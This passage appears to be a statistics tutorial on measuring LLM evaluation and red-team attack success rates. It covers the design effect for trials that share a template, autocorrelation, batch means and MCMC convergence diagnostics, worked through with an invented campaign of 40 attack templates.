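Undecided runs have to stay in the count. Titz (2022), in *Introducing fastpos*, found that the original corridor program had dropped samples that never settled, so it underestimated the required sample size. The error was small (473 cases instead of 478 in one comparison) because only about one sample in 700 was dropped. Titz warns that the error can be larger with a narrow corridor. It would certainly matter in Sarkar's data, where up to half of the combinations were undecided. Among those that settled earlier, the median was a single run under both tolerances. An evaluator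 who left out the undecided combinations could therefore report that one run is normally enough, when that describes only the easier cases.

Evaluators should also state the units of the tolerance. For an attack success rate of 12%, "within 2%" could mean within 2 percentage points, or within 2% of 12%, which is 0.24 points. The 1.1-point rise at the end of the invented campaign is within the tolerance only under the first reading.

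With either repair, successive running averages still share most of their trials. The average at trial 1,000 includes all 900 trials behind the average at trial 900, so the two are bound to be similar. It is better to compare blocks that have no trials in common. In the invented campaign, the rate was 10.9% in the first 900 trials and 22.0% in the last 100, a difference of 11.1 percentage points. If the trials were independent and the rate constant, the standard error of this difference would be 3.4 points, so the observed difference is 3.2 standard errors.

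Comparing the running average's movement with its expected size gives the same answer, since 1.1 points is also 3.2 times the expected 0.34. The fault in the window rule is that its tolerance stays at 2 points while the movements it is supposed to detect keep shrinking.

Comparing blocks requires some care:

- The evaluator should choose the blocks before seeing the results. The two halves of the campaign have rates of 10.4% and 13.6%, only 1.6 standard errors apart, so a comparison of halves would have missed the late jump. Somebody who searches for the most unusual stretch, on the other hand, will find one in almost any run.
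- Small blocks vary a lot. With a constant rate of 12%, ten independent blocks of 100 trials would typically span about 10 points from lowest to highest. Visible differences between blocks are therefore normal, and it takes a formal test for a changed rate to decide whether they are too large.
- Each block needs a similar mix of prompts. If a team runs its templates one after another, a comparison of blocks is mostly a comparison of templates. The invented campaign avoided this by using a random, interleaved order.

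Two blocks that do not differ significantly may still have different rates, especially if the blocks are small. To claim that the rates are close enough, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, with the largest acceptable difference agreed in advance.

### Two published rules of thumb

Some studies report how many repetitions it takes for results to settle. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sent models the same safety-related prompts and measured how often the responses failed, for example by not refusing a harmful request. Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rates stabilised after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and that further samples reduced uncertainty by less and less. The published curve of failure rate against number of samples comes from one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, whose average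 failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

Broadwater sets no tolerance for calling a result "stabilised", and the standard error provides no natural stopping point because it keeps falling as samples are added. If the samples are independent, it falls by 37% between 20 and 50 samples and by another 29% between 50 and 100. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that the resulting uncertainty estimate may be too small.

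The curve is also an average over many prompts, so it is much smoother than the curve for any single prompt. For a prompt with a 5.5% failure rate, 20 samples have about a one in three chance of containing no failures. Even with 50 samples, the standard error is 3.2 points, more than half of the rate. The main comparison used 90 prompts, which would give 4,500 responses at 50 samples each. Random variation between repetitions would then add only about 0.3 points to the standard error of the average. So 20 to 50 samples per prompt may be a sensible number for estimating the average over a fixed set of that size, but it is too few to estimate the rate for each prompt precisely.

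The second rule of thumb is lower, at five attempts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests that government AI institutes from several countries ran together to compare methods. In the cybersecurity part, two unnamed models attempted each of 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode ten times. The testers plotted the average success rate and its standard deviation against the number of attempts. They found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and that ten attempts were not significantly better than five. The decrease was clearer on Intercode than on Cybench.

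If attempts are independent, going from five to ten should still reduce the part of the standard error that comes from repetition by 29%. This reduction might not be visible if differences between tasks account for most of the uncertainty, because more attempts at the same tasks don't reduce that part. It also might not be visible if the reported figure is the standard deviation between attempts. That measures how much individual attempts differ, so with more data it settles at some value instead of shrinking towards zero.

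Five attempts may well be enough to estimate the average over these tasks with these two models, but the estimate for any single task is much less precise. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so on 45. If a task has a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points after five attempts and 16 after ten.

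### What the plot is still good for

A running-average plot is better for detecting instability than for confirming stability. Late in a run, each trial changes the average so little that any visible movement deserves attention. The 1.1-point rise at the end of the invented campaign would rarely occur if the rate were constant, even though it looks small.

Guide curves make such movements easier to see. Schönbrodt and Perugini drew the 95% interval around their final value at every sample size, which forms a funnel that narrows from left to right. For the running average of a single campaign, this funnel is too wide near the end, because the earlier averages and the final one share most of their trials. A better guide at trial m of a run with n trials is

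final average ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/m − 1/n))

This funnel closes at the last trial. At trial 500 of the invented campaign, it runs from 10.0% to 14.0%, and the running average of 10.4% lies inside it. At trial 900, it runs from 11.3% to 12.7%, and the average of 10.9% lies outside. With these guide curves on the plot, the team would have seen that something unusual happened in the last 100 trials.

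The plot also helps find faults in the test itself, particularly early on. If an expired login makes every attempt fail from trial 50 onwards, the average will halve by trial 100. The same fault at trial 900 would lower it by only 1.1 points by the end, so the evaluator should plot the rate in each block alongside the running average.

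## Trials that share a prompt, template or attack method

The naive interval of plus or minus 2.0 points around the invented campaign's 12% is calculated as if the 1,000 trials were independent, but they came from only 40 templates. If a template has succeeded in 12 of its first 24 attempts, its next attempt has nearly an even chance of success, far above 12%. Each attempt therefore partly repeats information from the template's other attempts. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of each household, and evaluators can use their correction.

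### The design effect

Suppose a campaign has C clusters of m trials each, for n = C × m trials in total. Let v be the variance of a single outcome, which is p(1 − p) if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of the total number of successes is nv plus the covariance (a measure of how much two outcomes vary together) for every ordered pair of different trials.

If the clusters are independent, two trials from different clusters have a covariance of zero. Two trials from the same cluster have a covariance of ρv, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Each trial has m − 1 partners in its cluster, so

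variance of the total = nv + n(m − 1)ρv

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the rate:

variance of the rate = (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor, v/n, is the square of the simple standard error. The second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. It multiplies the variance, so the interval widens by its square root. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision:

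effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

All n trials count in full when ρ is 0, but each cluster counts as a single trial when ρ is 1, because the design effect is then m. For values in between, adding attempts to the same clusters raises both n and the design effect, so the effective sample size approaches a limit of C/ρ.

The reason for the limit is easier to see if the variance is split into two parts. A share ρ of v lies between clusters, because some templates are better than others. The rest lies within clusters, because the same template sometimes works and sometimes fails. The variance of the rate is then

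ρv/C + (1 − ρ)v/(Cm)

More attempts per template shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of templates, and no amount of repetition reduces it.

### The campaign's real interval

Suppose the campaign's success rate was steady, leaving aside the jump in the last 100 trials. With 25 attempts per template and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/122), or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the success rate across the population of templates is therefore 12% plus or minus 5.8 points, or about 6% to 18%.

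If the team only wants the rate for these 40 templates, the between-template term drops out because the set of templates is fixed, and the interval is plus or minus 1.7 points. The naive interval of plus or minus 2.0 points is slightly too wide for this purpose, because it counts lasting differences between templates as random noise. It is far too narrow for estimating the rate across the population of templates.

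A case falls between these two if the 40 templates are a random sample from a finite pool of T templates and the target is the average over that pool. The between-template term is then multiplied by 1 − 40/T. For a pool of 60, the interval would be plus or minus 3.6 points.

The next table shows how little further repetition would help if the population rate is the target:

| Attempts with each of the 40 templates | Trials | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
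|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | ± 10.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 | ± 6.7 points |
| 25 | 1,000 | 8.2 | 122 | ± 5.8 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 | ± 5.6 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 133 | ± 5.5 points |

The last 800 of the campaign's 1,000 trials narrowed the interval by only 0.9 points. If the team kept running trials with the same templates, the running average would almost stop changing while the interval stayed above 5 points.

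To reach plus or minus 3 points, the team would need an effective sample size of 0.1056 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 451. Multiplying this by the design effect and dividing by the attempts per template gives the number of templates:

| Attempts per template | Templates needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | 451 |
| 5 | 199 | 995 |
| 25 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Unlimited | 136 | Unlimited |

With 199 templates and five attempts each, the team could run about as many trials as before and nearly halve the width of the interval.

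### The effect on any-of-k rates

Clustering also changes the any-of-k rate itself. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, 96% of templates would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The share is smaller if success rates differ between templates, as they do here.

Calculating it requires an assumption about how success rates vary between templates. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use for repeated judgments by language models. Each template gets its own success probability from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and its attempts are independent once that probability is set. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that all k attempts fail is the product of

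((1 − p)s + i) / (s + i)

for i from 0 to k − 1. For p = 12% and ρ = 0.3, s is 2.33. The chance of 25 failures is about 46%, so the any-of-25 rate is about 54%.

The rate is far below 96% because each failure makes it more likely that the template is weak. The first attempt has a 12% chance of success, but after 24 failures the 25th has only about 1%.

The average and the intraclass correlation alone don't determine the any-of-25 rate. The earlier example of 8 strong templates and 32 weak ones had the same average and almost the same correlation, but an any-of-25 rate of 63%. A team that has made all 25 attempts should therefore report the observed share of templates with at least one success, and use the model only for predictions. This share is much less precise than the per-attempt rate, because each template provides only one any-of-25 result. With 40 templates and a share of 54%, the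 interval for the wider population of templates is roughly plus or minus 15 points.

### Computing the interval from results

An evaluator with finished results doesn't have to know ρ to get a valid interval. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations for all pairs of trials in the same cluster to the ordinary variance:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

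Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different trials in the same cluster, p is the overall rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of such trials. If trials in a cluster tend to land on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For successes and failures, the formula reduces almost exactly to

SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √(Σ (successes in cluster − p × trials in cluster)²)

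with one term for each cluster. Suppose that in the invented campaign 8 templates succeeded 12 times each, 24 succeeded once and 8 never did, which makes 120 successes. At the overall rate, each template would have had 3. The squared differences add up to 8 × 81 + 24 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 816. The square root of 816 is 28.6, and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 2.9 points, against 1.0 by the simple formula.

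Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage, it was 1.10.

Planning a new campaign does require an estimate of ρ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate it from a pilot in which each prompt gets at least two attempts:

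1. For each prompt, compute the success rate r and the quantity r(1 − r) × m/(m − 1). The average of this quantity over all prompts is the within-prompt variance, W.
2. Compute the variance of the rates r across prompts and subtract W/m. The result is the between-prompt variance, B. The subtraction is necessary because the observed rates would differ by chance even if all prompts were equally effective.
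3. Divide B by B + W to get ρ.

For the 40 results in the example above, W is 0.076 and B is 0.030, so ρ is 0.29. With a small pilot, B can be negative, and evaluators then usually set it to zero.

Two or three attempts per prompt are usually enough for a pilot, provided it has enough prompts. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict ρ for the other half, and were off by about 0.1 on average. With all five runs the error was still 0.08, because most of it came from how the problems were split.

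*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such estimates predict the spread of later scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Predictions from pilots built from 15 original questions were nearly always within about 16% of the measured value. With pilots built from six questions, some predictions were 38% too low.

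Evaluators can use public results from earlier systems instead of running a new pilot. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues, Qiu found that the results of three earlier systems predicted the effect of clustering for a typical new system about as well as the results of ten. The prediction for any particular system can still be far off, because ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. Evaluators should therefore re-estimate ρ once they have their own results.

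### How strongly real trials are correlated

Repeated runs of the same prompt tend to agree most. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two prompt styles and five runs each, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's own judge tested every program. For the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

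With ρ this high, repeating each problem adds little precision. Unlimited runs would divide the variance by at most 1/ρ compared with a single run per problem. This would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most variable answers. An analyst who pooled all five runs as independent trials would get an interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

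Repeated ratings from a model judge can be even more alike. Zhang and Martinez asked seven open-weight models whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. They collected ten ratings per answer at a temperature of 0.7, under three prompt conditions. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings of an answer carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

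Under the standard prompt, increasing the least correlated judge's ratings from ten to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers, so these figures don't simply reflect the difference between the two groups. A judge that rates an answer wrongly will usually rate it wrongly again. A team that wants to measure its judge's error rate should therefore have people label more answers, because having the judge rate the same ones again adds very little information.

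Results on variants of one template can also be highly correlated, even though the prompts differ. In Qiu's experiment, a small mathematics model answered sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ρ for variants of a template was 0.74.

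By the simple formula, this ρ should make the standard deviation about 2.8 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.74)), but the measured ratio was about 3.5. The difference arose because the sets with 100 templates each used a large share of the finite pool, so they overlapped and their scores varied less. Qiu's prediction matched almost exactly once it allowed for this overlap.

The 95% intervals that assumed independence were about equally wide in both designs, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with 10.

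*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial maintenance benchmark with even more variants per source. Its 5,180 main questions come from 118 rules written by experts, or about 44 questions per rule. The paper reports an average ρ of 0.896, a design effect of about 40, and an effective sample size of about 130.

Their other results don't fit a ρ of 0.9. When they treated each rule as one observation, the intervals became 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones. This implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules was 0.22, but a ρ of 0.9 would require about 0.4.

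The figure of 0.896 may instead be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, a related coefficient that comes to about 0.9 when ρ is 0.2 and each rule has 44 questions. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't change the main conclusion about the leading models. With rules as the unit, the difference between the top two had a p-value of 0.51, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better. But the example shows why an evaluator should check that a design effect roughly agrees with a directly computed clustered standard error.

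Trials that share only a broad category are much less correlated. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.037 for tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole set still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared each pair of neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The outcome was the difference between the two models' scores on the same question. The median ρ of these differences within subjects was only 0.001, but subjects average about 859 questions, so the median design effect was still 1.88, and for one pair it was 31.5.

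Kotawala also counted the pairs for which the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size at least 80% of the time. Allowing for subjects raised this count from four of the nine pairs to six. For the pair with the largest design effect, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621.

### Why the values differ so much

| Study | Trials in the same cluster | Trials per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
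|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Runs of one coding problem | 5 | 0.74 (median) | 4.0 |
| Zhang and Martinez | One judge's ratings of one answer | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.4 |
| Qiu | Variants of one mathematics template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| De Silva and colleagues | Questions from one maintenance rule | 44 | 0.90 as reported, about 0.2 from the intervals | 40 or about 10 |
| Qiu | Tasks from one software repository | 20 | 0.037 | 1.7 |
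| Kotawala | Score differences within one subject | 859 | 0.001 (median) | 1.9 (median) |

Most of the variation comes from how much the trials in a cluster have in common. Runs of the same prompt differ only in the random draw of tokens, while two physics questions may have little in common beyond their subject label.

The value of ρ also depends on how widely the prompts vary in difficulty. In an example from Miller, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so two thirds of the variance lies within questions and ρ is one third. Values as high as 0.74 arise when most prompts almost always succeed or almost always fail. Attack templates could follow this pattern if a few exploit a real weakness and the safeguards block the rest.

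Lowering the temperature can also make results look more stable without making the population estimate more precise. At a temperature of 0, if the model's answers to each prompt never varied, all the variance would lie between prompts and ρ would be 1. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, going from temperature 1 to 0 removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them. Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures apply only to the temperature they used.

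ρ also depends on the outcome being measured. Kotawala measured differences between two models, and a question that is hard for both contributes a difference of zero. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore cancels out, leaving mainly one model's tendency to be better at particular subjects. A team comparing two versions of a system on the same attack templates can benefit in the same way. It should estimate ρ from the differences, because ρ for either version alone could be much higher.

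A low ρ can still increase the variance substantially, because the design effect also depends on the cluster size. A ρ of 0.01 adds 4% to the variance with 5 trials per cluster but makes it almost ten times as large with 859. Reusing a value of ρ from another study is risky without checking that the clusters, the temperature and the outcome are similar.

### How many attempts per prompt

If new prompts cost nothing, one attempt per prompt is the most efficient design for estimating a population rate. In practice, somebody has to write and check each prompt. Suppose a new prompt costs c(prompt) and each attempt costs c(attempt). For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the number of attempts per prompt that minimises the variance as

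m* = √( ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × c(prompt)/c(attempt) )

The best number of attempts per template rises with the cost of a template relative to an attempt, and falls as ρ rises. For the invented campaign, with ρ at 0.3, it is 1.5 times the square root of that cost ratio. If a template costs as much as ten attempts, the best number is about five (4.8). The 199 templates with five attempts each would then cost as much as 2,985 attempts, compared with 5,180 for the 148 templates with 25 attempts each. The team's choice of 25 would be best only if a template cost as much as about 268 attempts.

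A long agent run may cost more than writing its prompt, in which case the formula gives one or two attempts per prompt, even with a moderate ρ.

The number of runs only needs to be approximately right, because the variance changes slowly near the optimum. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, using 5 runs when 16 would be ideal makes the interval 1.3% wider, and using 5 when 1.6 would be ideal makes it 9% wider.

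They still recommend two or three runs per prompt. A single run per prompt gives a valid interval for the population, but it can't show how much of the variance lies within prompts. Without that figure, the evaluator can't calculate ρ, give an interval for the fixed set or judge whether more repetition would help. The formula applies only to per-attempt rates. An evaluator who wants an any-of-25 rate needs 25 attempts with each prompt, or a statistical model to estimate the results of the missing ones.

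### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation depends on choosing clusters by a feature whose mix could have differed in another sample. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters. The design effect predicted the spread of scores well when each sample contained only 12 of the combinations. When every sample had the same mix, the clustering problem disappeared, and ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

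The same question arises for the subjects in MMLU-Pro. If the benchmark's 14 subjects are the only ones of interest, differences between them are not sampling error. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis, and the result depends on the grouping. The benchmark was too small for four pairs with random groups, five with each subject split in two, and nine with groups based on difficulty.

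Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. The 40 templates in the invented campaign might come from eight attack methods, such as role play or translation into another language, with five templates for each. If half of the variance between templates is variance between methods, and the team wants to generalise to new methods, the interval grows from plus or minus 5.8 points to plus or minus 9.7. The evaluator should therefore cluster by the broadest source that the claim treats as a sample. Here, the evaluator would calculate the clustered standard error by adding up the successes for each method instead of each template.

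But eight methods are too few for that standard error to be reliable. With few clusters, there is little information about how much clusters differ, and the estimated standard error tends to be too small. Qiu tested a similar method, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the results and measures how much the rate varies. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 mathematics templates, 53% with two software repositories, and never with only one repository. Results from a single repository provide no information about how another would differ.

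A partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The value depends on the number of clusters. It is 2.36 for eight clusters and 2.02 for 40, which would widen the campaign's interval from 5.8 to 6.0 points.

A better remedy is to take ρ from a pilot or earlier results that include more clusters. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated this way, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. This did not work for any-of-16 rates, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

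The formula also assumes that clusters are equal in size. If they aren't, m has to be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, because large clusters contribute many more correlated pairs. Suppose the team had made 45 attempts with each of 20 templates and 5 with each of the other 20. The average would still be 25, but m would be 41, giving a design effect of 13 and an interval of plus or minus 7.3 points.

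Averaging the 40 templates' rates with equal weight would reduce this to 6.2 points and keep the most heavily tested templates from dominating the result. Neither average is reliable if the testers chose the number of attempts based on the outcomes, for example by spending more time on templates that had started to work.

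## Trials correlated in time and rates that drift

The clustering correction does not account for the order of the trials, which matters when something that affects the results lasts longer than one trial. Examples are a busy server, a conversation that continues over several attempts, or a trick that an attacker has just discovered. Such causes can produce trials that are correlated in time or a rate that drifts, and the two look alike on a chart.

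In a steady process, neighbouring trials tend to have the same outcome, but the overall success probability and the pattern of correlation don't change during the run. Statisticians call such a process stationary and the correlation between nearby trials autocorrelation. Suppose an attempt has a 56% chance of success after a success and a 6% chance after a failure. Successes will come in bursts, but the long-run success rate stays at 12%.

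In a drifting process, the underlying rate changes. If the chance of success is 8% for the first 500 trials and 16% for the next 500, the average is also 12%.

More trials cure the first problem, because the bursts average out, but not the second.

### How autocorrelation widens the interval

The variance of a rate from n autocorrelated trials, as *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives it, is

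variance of the rate = (v/n) × (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × r(k))

Here v is the variance of a single outcome, r(k) is the correlation between trials k places apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. As with clusters, each pair of trials adds its covariance twice to the variance of the total, and a run contains n − k pairs that are k places apart.

When the run is long, the weights (1 − k/n) are close to 1 at every lag k where the correlation r(k) is not negligible, so the second factor is approximately 1 + 2 × Σ r(k). As with the design effect, dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size.

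If the correlation decays geometrically, so that r(k) = r^k, the sum is r/(1 − r) and the factor becomes

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

The bursty process above behaves in this way, with r = 0.5. The factor is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so 1,000 trials are worth about 333 independent ones. For a rate of 12%, the effect of other values is:

| Correlation between neighbours | Variance multiplied by | Effective sample size of 1,000 trials | 95% interval |
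|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ± 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 818 | ± 2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 538 | ± 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 333 | ± 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 111 | ± 6.0 points |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 53 | ± 8.8 points |

When trials are correlated in time, the effective sample size keeps growing in proportion to n rather than approaching a ceiling, as it does with a fixed set of templates, because trials that are far apart are practically independent. At r = 0.5, the team would need three times as many trials to get the same precision as with independent trials.

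An evaluator could estimate each r(k) from the results, but with 1,000 trials each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so a sum over hundreds of lags would be mostly noise. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, therefore add the correlations in pairs and stop when a pair's sum is no longer positive.

### Batch means

The batch-means method avoids estimating the correlations. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommend it because it is easy to carry out:

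1. Keep the trials in the order they ran and cut them into a batches of b consecutive trials.
2. Compute the success rate in each batch.
3. Compute the variance of these rates, dividing the sum of squared deviations by a − 1.
4. Divide that variance by a and take the square root. This is the standard error of the overall rate.
5. Multiply the standard error by the value from the t distribution with a − 1 degrees of freedom to get the half-width of the interval.

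The method works because most trials are in the same batch as their neighbours. If the batches are much longer than the bursts, the batch rates are nearly independent, and their scatter already includes the effect of autocorrelation.

The standard error is too small when batches are too short, and unreliable when there are too few of them. Flegal and colleagues suggest a batch length of about the square root of n, so that both batch length and the number of batches grow with the run. For 1,000 trials, this gives 32 batches of 31, with eight trials left over. Batches of that length are long enough if the correlation between neighbouring trials is 0.5, but at 0.9 the standard error would still be about a sixth too small. *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2008) derives the best batch length only up to an unknown constant, so the square root remains a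 rule of thumb.

For simpler arithmetic, this example uses ten batches of 100 from the invented campaign, with assumed counts of 9, 12, 10, 13, 8, 11, 14, 9, 12 and 22 successes, which agree with the totals given earlier. The squared deviations from the average of 12 sum to 144. Dividing by 9 gives a variance of 16, so the standard deviation of the batch rates is 4 points and the standard error of the overall rate is 4/√10, about 1.3 points. The t value for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26, so the interval is plus or minus 2.9 points.

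This interval is a poor summary of the campaign. The last batch contributes 100 of the 144, so the calculation treats a possible change in the system as ordinary noise.

The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty about new templates, which is what widened the clustered interval to plus or minus 5.8 points. In a random order, the chance that two trials share a template is 24/999, or 2.4%, so their average correlation is 0.024 × 0.3, about 0.007, however far apart they are. This is too small to detect at any single lag, but including it at all 999 lags in the variance formula gives a factor of 8.2, the design effect from the previous section. Batch rates don't reveal it because every batch draws on the same 40 templates. An evaluator with interleaved trials still needs the clustered standard error for any claim about a population of prompts.

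### What carries over from simulation

Statisticians met these problems in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a simulation method that produces a long series of random draws, each depending on the one before. The draws start from an arbitrary point, and their average is the estimate. Roy's (2019) review, *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, separates two questions that an evaluator also has to answer about a success rate: whether the series has reached its steady state, and whether the average is close enough to the true value.

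The first draws of a simulation may reflect its starting point, so users often discard them as a warm-up period. Flegal and colleagues, for example, estimated a quantity whose true value was 2. With 1,000 draws, they got 2.003 from a sensible starting point and 13.06 from an extreme one. The second estimate had a standard error of 11.01, which was large enough to suggest that it was unreliable.

In an evaluation, the equivalent of a bad starting point might be a misconfigured tool or a server that needs several requests to reach its normal state. If the team knows of such a fault, it can discard the affected trials, preferably under a rule written before the run. It should not discard early trials merely because their rate looks different. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran 15 automated attack conversations of up to ten rounds. Four succeeded, three of them in the first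 round, so dropping that round as a warm-up would have removed most of the successes.

Discarding good data also reduces precision. In another test by Flegal and colleagues, the series began in their steady state, so they needed no warm-up. Discarding the first half of each series, as one popular method does by default, nearly doubled the average squared error.

**Comparing early with late.** Geweke's test, from Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*, compares the averages of two separate parts of one series. *A practical sequential stopping rule for high-dimensional MCMC* (2014) gives the usual version, which sets the first 10% of the series against the last 50%:

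z = (early average − late average) / √(s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two parts, and s₁ and s₂ are each part's single-outcome variance multiplied by its autocorrelation factor. A z above about 2 or below about −2 suggests that the averages differ.

In the invented campaign, the rate was 9% in the first 100 trials and 13.6% in the last 500. After allowing for the templates, z is about −1.5, so the campaign passes the test. The test is designed to find an unusual beginning, but here the unusual stretch is at the end, where it is averaged with 400 ordinary trials. Comparing the first 50% with the last 10% would give a difference of 3.9 standard errors. An evaluator who is worried about drift should plan to make the comparison in both directions.

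*A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) warns that passing the test doesn't prove the series is steady. The result can also depend heavily on how the user estimates s₁ and s₂. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) describes the test as very sensitive to a setting in that calculation.

Some users repeat the test to decide how much warm-up to drop. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014) compares the first 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the series with the last half, and stops as soon as one comparison passes. If all three fail, it starts again with new random numbers. Flegal and colleagues caution that using diagnostics to choose the warm-up can bias the estimate. A red team that restarted its campaign after every failed test and published only the run that passed would also hide evidence of instability.

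**Comparing parallel series.** In *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, a comment on Geweke's paper, Gelman, Rubin and colleagues (1992) objected that a single series can contain long-range dependence that is undetectable from that series alone. They proposed running several series from widely spread starting points and comparing the variation between series with the variation within each one.

Vehtari and colleagues describe the current form of their statistic, called R-hat. First split each series in half, so that a change partway through also counts as a difference. Let N be the number of trials in each half, W the average variance of the outcomes within the halves, and b the variance of the halves' success rates. Then

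R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + b/W)

If all the halves have the same underlying rate, R-hat is close to 1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four series, an R-hat below 1.01 (an older rule allowed 1.1) and an effective sample size above 400.

For success rates, even an R-hat threshold of 1.01 is far too lenient. Suppose a team runs four parallel campaigns of 1,000 trials each, with an average success rate of 12%. R-hat stays below 1.01 until the standard deviation of the eight half-campaign rates reaches 4.8 percentage points, although chance alone would produce only about 1.5. The two halves of the invented campaign, at 10.4% and 13.6%, have an R-hat of 1.001. R-hat is this lenient because it compares differences between averages with the spread of single outcomes, which is very wide when every outcome is 0 or 1.

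A more useful ratio for this purpose is N × b/W, which should be near 1 if the trials are independent and the rate is the same everywhere. It would be about 11 at an R-hat of 1.01. The newer refinements by Vehtari and colleagues replace values with their ranks. This makes no difference to pass-or-fail outcomes with a rate below 50%, because there are only two values to rank, but it can help with graded scores or the number of steps an agent completed.

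Flegal and colleagues object more generally that R-hat doesn't measure the error of the average. In 1,000 repetitions of a problem with a known answer, a rule that stopped two series at an R-hat of 1.1 ended at the minimum of 400 draws 58% of the time. They then compared a stricter R-hat rule with a rule based on the batch-means interval. Both used a little over 5,000 draws on average, but the squared error under the R-hat rule was 3.6 times as large. When they kept all the draws instead of discarding half of each series, it was still 1.9 times as large. Parallel campaigns are still worth running because they can reveal differences that one campaign would miss, but measuring precision requires a separate estimate, such as clustered or batch-means standard errors.

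### Where red-team data break the assumptions

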